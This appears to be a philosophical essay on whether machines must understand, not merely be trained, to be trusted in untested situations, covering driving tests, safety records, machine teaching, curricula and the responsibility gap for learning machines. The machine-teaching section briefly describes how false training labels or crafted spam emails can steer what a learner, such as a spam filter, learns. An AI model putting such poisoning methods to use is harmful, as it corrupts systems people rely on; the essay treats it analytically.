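The British practical driving test takes about 40 minutes. If a driver then spends 200 hours a year on the road for fifty years, she drives for 10,000 hours, or 15,000 times as long as the test. The examiner probably never saw her meet a flood, a dark junction or a police officer waving cars through a red light. Her licence covers all three. Someone who thinks that trust in new situations requires education can argue from this as follows:

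1. Tests and past performance cover only a few of the situations that a driver will meet.
2. We are justified in relying on a driver in an untested situation only if we have some reason to expect good driving there.
3. With people, our reason is that we presume they understand what they are doing.
4. A machine that has not learned in the educational sense gives us no such reason, and nothing else can take its place.
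5. So we are not justified in relying on such a machine in untested situations.

The third premise explains why such a short test can be useful. A 17-year-old candidate has known for years that children run after balls, that water can hide a hole, and that a police officer's signal overrides a traffic light. The examiner can safely assume this knowledge and concentrate on steering and mirrors. If engineers trained a machine on the streets around the test centre until it passed, the pass would be much weaker evidence that it could drive safely.

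Matthias (2004) remarks in *The responsibility gap* that people hold examinations because they cannot look into one another's heads. But examinations can mislead. The pupil in Wittgenstein's example wrote the even numbers correctly up to 1,000 and then went wrong. Likewise, a machine could pass every test this year and still behave badly from next January.

### The argument from records and limits

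Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists did not find out how it works until about 1971. In between, doctors had good reason to prescribe it, because they knew what it had done for earlier patients. The case against requiring education starts from examples like this:

1. We are justified in relying on something if the risk is low enough, given what is at stake and what the alternatives are.
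2. A long record shows how large the risk is under the conditions in which people collected it.
3. Outside those conditions, stated limits and a safe fallback can keep the risk low.
4. None of this requires the thing we rely on to understand anything.
5. So we can be justified in relying on a machine that has not learned in the educational sense, even where something new may happen.

Under the first premise, the standard for trust depends on the job. A farmer might accept a robot that drops one pepper in ten, but nobody would accept that failure rate in a robot lifting children out of a sinking boat. For machines that change during use, *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) recommends monitoring them while they run to make sure they do not become untrustworthy.

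Defenders of this argument can add that educated people also fail when something surprises them. Five human drivers passed the school bus in Austin on the morning that a Waymo did, and most of Gick and Holyoak's readers did not apply the general's plan to the tumour until somebody suggested it. These failures show that understanding gives a weaker guarantee than the licence argument suggests. They do not refute that argument, because understanding can be necessary without being sufficient, just as drivers need to see but can still crash with perfect eyesight.

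### Which premises hold up?

The first two premises of the licence argument seem right. Waymo tested its August 2025 software before releasing it, and the cars then drove past school buses.

The third premise is only partly right. Understanding does seem to help when conditions change, as it did for the children who had heard how light bends in water before the experimenters changed the depth. But examiners can also rely on the record of earlier drivers. Tens of millions of people have passed similar tests and coped with most of what they met afterwards, so an examiner doesn't need a theory of what goes on in the next candidate's head to expect her to cope too. The authorities also do not trust new drivers completely. Many American states forbid newly licensed teenagers to drive late at night or with several friends in the car. Under the argument from records, machines should have stated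 limits too.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Cully's damaged robot found a new way to walk without having a concept of a leg. A handler may rely on a rescue dog that has never seen an avalanche to dig through one, because the dog has adapted to other harsh conditions. People can test this adaptability and rely on it.

A bridge can also be reliable under a load it has never carried. Engineers understand steel and can calculate what will happen, so their understanding can justify our reliance on the bridge even though the bridge itself understands nothing.

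This substitute is harder to find when the machine learns. The University of Bristol's *Ethics*, a page from a research project on autonomous systems whose functions change, calls trust that rests only on a record of reliable performance "naïve". It adds that our trust becomes less naïve as we understand how and why a thing works. In a 2023 review of the literature on such systems, the project's researchers found that most of the difficulty arises because nobody can fully explain what the systems do and because their behaviour fluctuates.

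If a machine's behaviour fluctuates, its record may come from a version that no longer exists. If nobody can explain its behaviour, nobody can calculate what it will do in situations the record doesn't cover. People can often manage with one of these problems. Aspirin was unexplained for decades, but it did not change. Gordon's rovers change, but a computer can search their plans completely. A large neural network that keeps learning has both problems.

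According to the Bristol review, the literature recommends building ethics into such systems from the design stage, backed by enforceable standards and laws. The review doesn't measure how often these characteristics cause harm, and the researchers' concerns it collects may be incomplete. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed work from two major AI ethics conferences and found that it often focuses on technical qualities such as accuracy and robustness and neglects the social setting in which people use the systems. For a taxi, that setting includes the remote workers who answer its queries.

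The third premise, about limits and fallbacks, is the weakest in the argument from records. To see how much the argument depends on it, suppose that 100 in every 100,000 taxi trips involve a situation outside the car's limits. The car recognises 95 of these situations and stops, which is safe 99% of the time. It misses the other 5 and drives on, and half of those trips end badly.

| Assumptions | Bad outcomes after stopping | Bad outcomes after driving on | Total |
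|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.95 | 2.5 | 3.45 |
| The car recognises 99 situations instead of 95 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.49 |
| The car copes with 90% of the situations it misses, instead of half | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| Stopping is safe only 80% of the time | 19 | 2.5 | 21.5 |

When stopping is nearly always safe, the operator gains about as much from improving the car's ability to recognise its limits as from improving its ability to cope beyond them. In the last row, most of the harm comes from the fallback itself, so better recognition would hardly help, and the car would need to handle more of the situations without stopping. The same applies to an aircraft from take-off to landing.

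Recognising a limit can itself take some understanding. The Waymo that drove into deep water in April 2026 had detected that the water might be impassable, but that was not enough to make it stop. A cruder system could stop for anything unfamiliar without understanding what matters in the scene, but it would stop for many harmless things.

We think people can rely on a machine in new situations without it having learned in the educational sense, provided its limits are easy to recognise and stopping is safe, as in many warehouses. If either condition fails, someone has to work out what matters in the new situation, and if no person can do so in time, the machine must. For the people relying on it, whether it does this dependably matters more than whether it understands. But understanding is the best explanation we have of how people manage it, and the licence argument is right that a record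 on familiar roads is poor evidence of this ability.

### Could we educate machines?

If understanding would help, researchers might try to educate machines instead of just training them. Several have proposed something under that name.

The most mathematical proposal comes from the computer scientist Xiaojin Zhu. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, turned the usual problem of machine learning round. Normally, an engineer has some data and wants a program that fits them. In machine teaching, the teacher already knows what the program should learn and looks for the best set of examples to teach it, often the smallest one. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write one version of this as

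choose D to minimise ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + η × ‖D‖₀,

where θ̂ = arg min over θ in Θ of [ Σ ℓ(x, y, θ) + λ × ‖θ‖² ]

The first line is the teacher's problem and the second is the learner's.

- D is the teaching set, and ‖D‖₀ is the number of examples in it.
- θ* stands for the internal numbers that the teacher wants the learner to have, and θ̂ for those it ends up with. ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² is the squared distance between them.
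- η is the price that the teacher puts on each extra example.
- Θ contains all the settings of the internal numbers that the learner could adopt, and θ is any one of them.
- x is an example, y is the answer that goes with it, and ℓ measures the learner's error on it. Σ adds up the errors over the whole teaching set.
- λ says how strongly the learner prefers small internal numbers, and ‖θ‖² measures how large they are. Engineers add this preference to stop a program from fitting accidents in its data.

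Good teaching can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a program has to learn how ripe a tomato must be for sale, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correct threshold is 0.3. If it is given random tomatoes labelled "sell" or "keep", it needs about 1,000 to find the threshold to within 0.001. If it can choose which tomatoes to have labelled, each label halves the remaining range, and it needs about 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to show it only two, one at 0.2995 labelled "keep" and one at 0.3005 labelled "sell".

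Zhu hoped to improve human education in the same way. He describes an experiment in which people learned to sort items into two categories on either side of a threshold. Those who studied examples chosen with a model of human memory got 72.5% of the test items right, slightly more than the 69.8% for those who studied random examples.

Applying the formula to the program that predicts house prices by multiplying floor area by w makes it clearer whether this is education. The teacher wants w to be 3 and shows the program one house, with an area of 1 and a price of 3. If λ is 0, the program learns the right number. If λ is 0.5, it settles on 2, because the total it minimises, (3 − w)² + 0.5 × w², is 3 when w is 2 and 4.5 when w is 3. An honest teacher can get closer to 3 by showing many houses or a very large one. But the formula favours a shorter lesson, which is to tell the program, falsely,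 that the one house sold for 4.5, so that it settles on exactly 3.

The program has now learned something true from false information. A pupil taught this way would have a correct belief but no grounds for it, and the formula does not include that as a loss. An attacker who sends a spam filter emails designed to teach it to let certain spam through is solving the same kind of problem with a different target. Zhu and colleagues discuss this case and also observe that most of the learners in this research do not anticipate being taught.

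A more basic difficulty with unexpected events is that the teacher has to know θ*, and nobody knows the right response to a situation nobody has thought of. Zhu and colleagues allow the teacher to replace the target with the learner's error on a set of test cases, but someone still has to think of those cases.

Leu and Tang (2019), in *On educating machine learners*, survey research that arranges a machine's lessons as a curriculum, usually from easy examples to hard ones. They want curricula to speed up learning and also to give a machine "training-induced value systems", acquired from its experience of the world and of other agents, so that it behaves as intended and learns whom to trust. In the management researchers' terms, the machine would then have integrity as well as competence.

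The studies Leu and Tang reported were much more modest. Most of those on trust dealt with resistance to corrupted training data. One deliberately mislabeled some of the handwritten digits in a training set, then used an evolutionary program to search for an order of presentation that would reduce the damage. This makes a machine harder to sabotage, but learning to read digits correctly does not give a network values. Leu and Tang call the analogy with human education "forced", because machines lack many of the abilities that make education possible for people. According to *Machine Education* (2020), research on machine teaching, with a few exceptions, merely breaks tasks into parts and engineers the data.

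Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito (2023) start from ethics in *(Machine) Learning to Be Like Thee?*, arguing that training is limited to a particular task, while education is broad. We train children to ride a bicycle but educate them in social values. While they are young, we also choose their books and keep some material away from them. Developers have often been less careful with machines. In 2016 Microsoft let its chatbot Tay learn from Twitter users, and in less than a day it was posting abuse. Amazon gave up a program for rating job applicants because it had learned from a mostly male workforce to prefer men.

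They propose three pillars for the education of algorithms:

- *Ethical data*, which people select, correct or create to support good decisions.
- *Ethical programming*, with rules that compensate for injustices in the data.
- *Ethical revision*, in which people correct the outputs and give feedback that the system has to follow.

We would call these sensible measures better-arranged training. They change what the machine does and could make it much fairer, but none of them requires it to understand why a decision is unfair. Peters would have said the same of a child with good habits who had never heard the reason for them. Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito hope for more later, including machines that reflect on their own conduct and explain their choices. For now, they conclude that developers need educating in moral philosophy, because an algorithm cannot decide what is fair. They also think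 education is probably necessary but not sufficient for good moral decisions, even in people.

Careful training has some value as a preparation for education. Children learn to share before they can say why, and their parents still consider that early training worthwhile. AI developers have begun to train language models on written principles together with the reasons for them, which is closer to what Peters wanted. To find out whether a model has grasped the reasons, researchers would need to test it on cases that the principles do not mention and that a model would get wrong if it had only memorised them.

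### Who is responsible when a learning machine does harm?

If a candle burns down a house because its owner left it beside the curtains, we hold the owner responsible, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. Matthias attributes the difference to control. A product's instructions, which for a candle are mostly common knowledge, tell the owner what to expect, so the owner is in control as long as the candle behaves as expected.

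Matthias argues that this arrangement no longer works for learning machines. In one of his examples, a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and she misses an important meeting. The owner did not tell it to do that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors. Since people are responsible only for what they can control, Matthias concludes that nobody is responsible, which he calls the *responsibility gap*. He thinks society must find a way to deal with this gap because it will not give up such machines.

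Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, accept that makers often cannot predict what a learning robot will do. For some tasks, theory guarantees that a program trained on enough random examples will probably be approximately correct, with, for example, a 99% chance of erring in no more than 1% of cases. But the guarantee depends on assumptions that engineers may be unable to check, such as that the training examples contain no mistakes. It also does not limit how bad the errors will be. A kitchen robot that errs in 1% of cases might spill a little water each time, or it might pour boiling water over someone.

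Developers usually rely on separate test examples and assume that these resemble what the robot will encounter in somebody's home. Marino and Tamburrini point out that this assumption is as hard to justify as any other inference from past cases to future ones, including the inferences people make.

Marino and Tamburrini reject Matthias's conclusion because the law often makes people pay for harm they did not control. Parents may have to pay for what their children break if they failed to educate or supervise them, and owners may have to pay for what their pets do. Producers may be liable because they profit from the product, on the old principle that whoever enjoys the benefits also bears the burdens. For learning robots, society would have to decide which risks are acceptable and who should compensate the victims. They think existing ideas of liability can be adapted to do this.

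That seems right about compensation. The executive can get her money back without anyone proving that an engineer was careless. But it leaves open whether anybody deserves blame, which was also part of Matthias's question.

We think even this part of the gap is smaller than Matthias suggests. Someone who lets off fireworks in a crowd can easily predict that they may hit somebody, even without knowing whom. In another of his examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. Although the manufacturer could not have foreseen the gallop, it could have foreseen that a robot that changes how it moves might go too fast near children, and it could have limited the speed. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling such machines without a proper warning. A gap remains where everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen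 even the kind of harm that occurred. Society can then share the cost through insurance or taxes, as it already does with accidents that are nobody's fault.

A good safety record does not settle who is responsible for failures either. Matthias observes that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, the question remains for the others. Waymo's crash figures may justify a parent's decision to let a child ride in its cars, but if a car injures the child, the parent will want someone to explain what happened and take responsibility for it.

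Drawing on other philosophers, Matthias describes responsible people as those who can explain their intentions when asked, or whom others can rightly resent, thank or blame. We take similar attitudes to people we trust in the fuller sense, but not to shelves we only rely on. Parents answer for a small child because she cannot yet answer for herself. As she comes to understand what she is doing and why it matters, she takes over that responsibility, and people begin to trust her as well as rely on her.

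Educational learning therefore seems more important for this kind of trust than for reliance. A machine with well-chosen training data may be safe to rely on, but it cannot take over responsibility from its makers unless it can give the real reasons for what it did and revise its behavior in light of them. Even that may not be enough, because a person who does wrong can feel guilt and lose something when punished, and we have no good evidence that a machine can do either.
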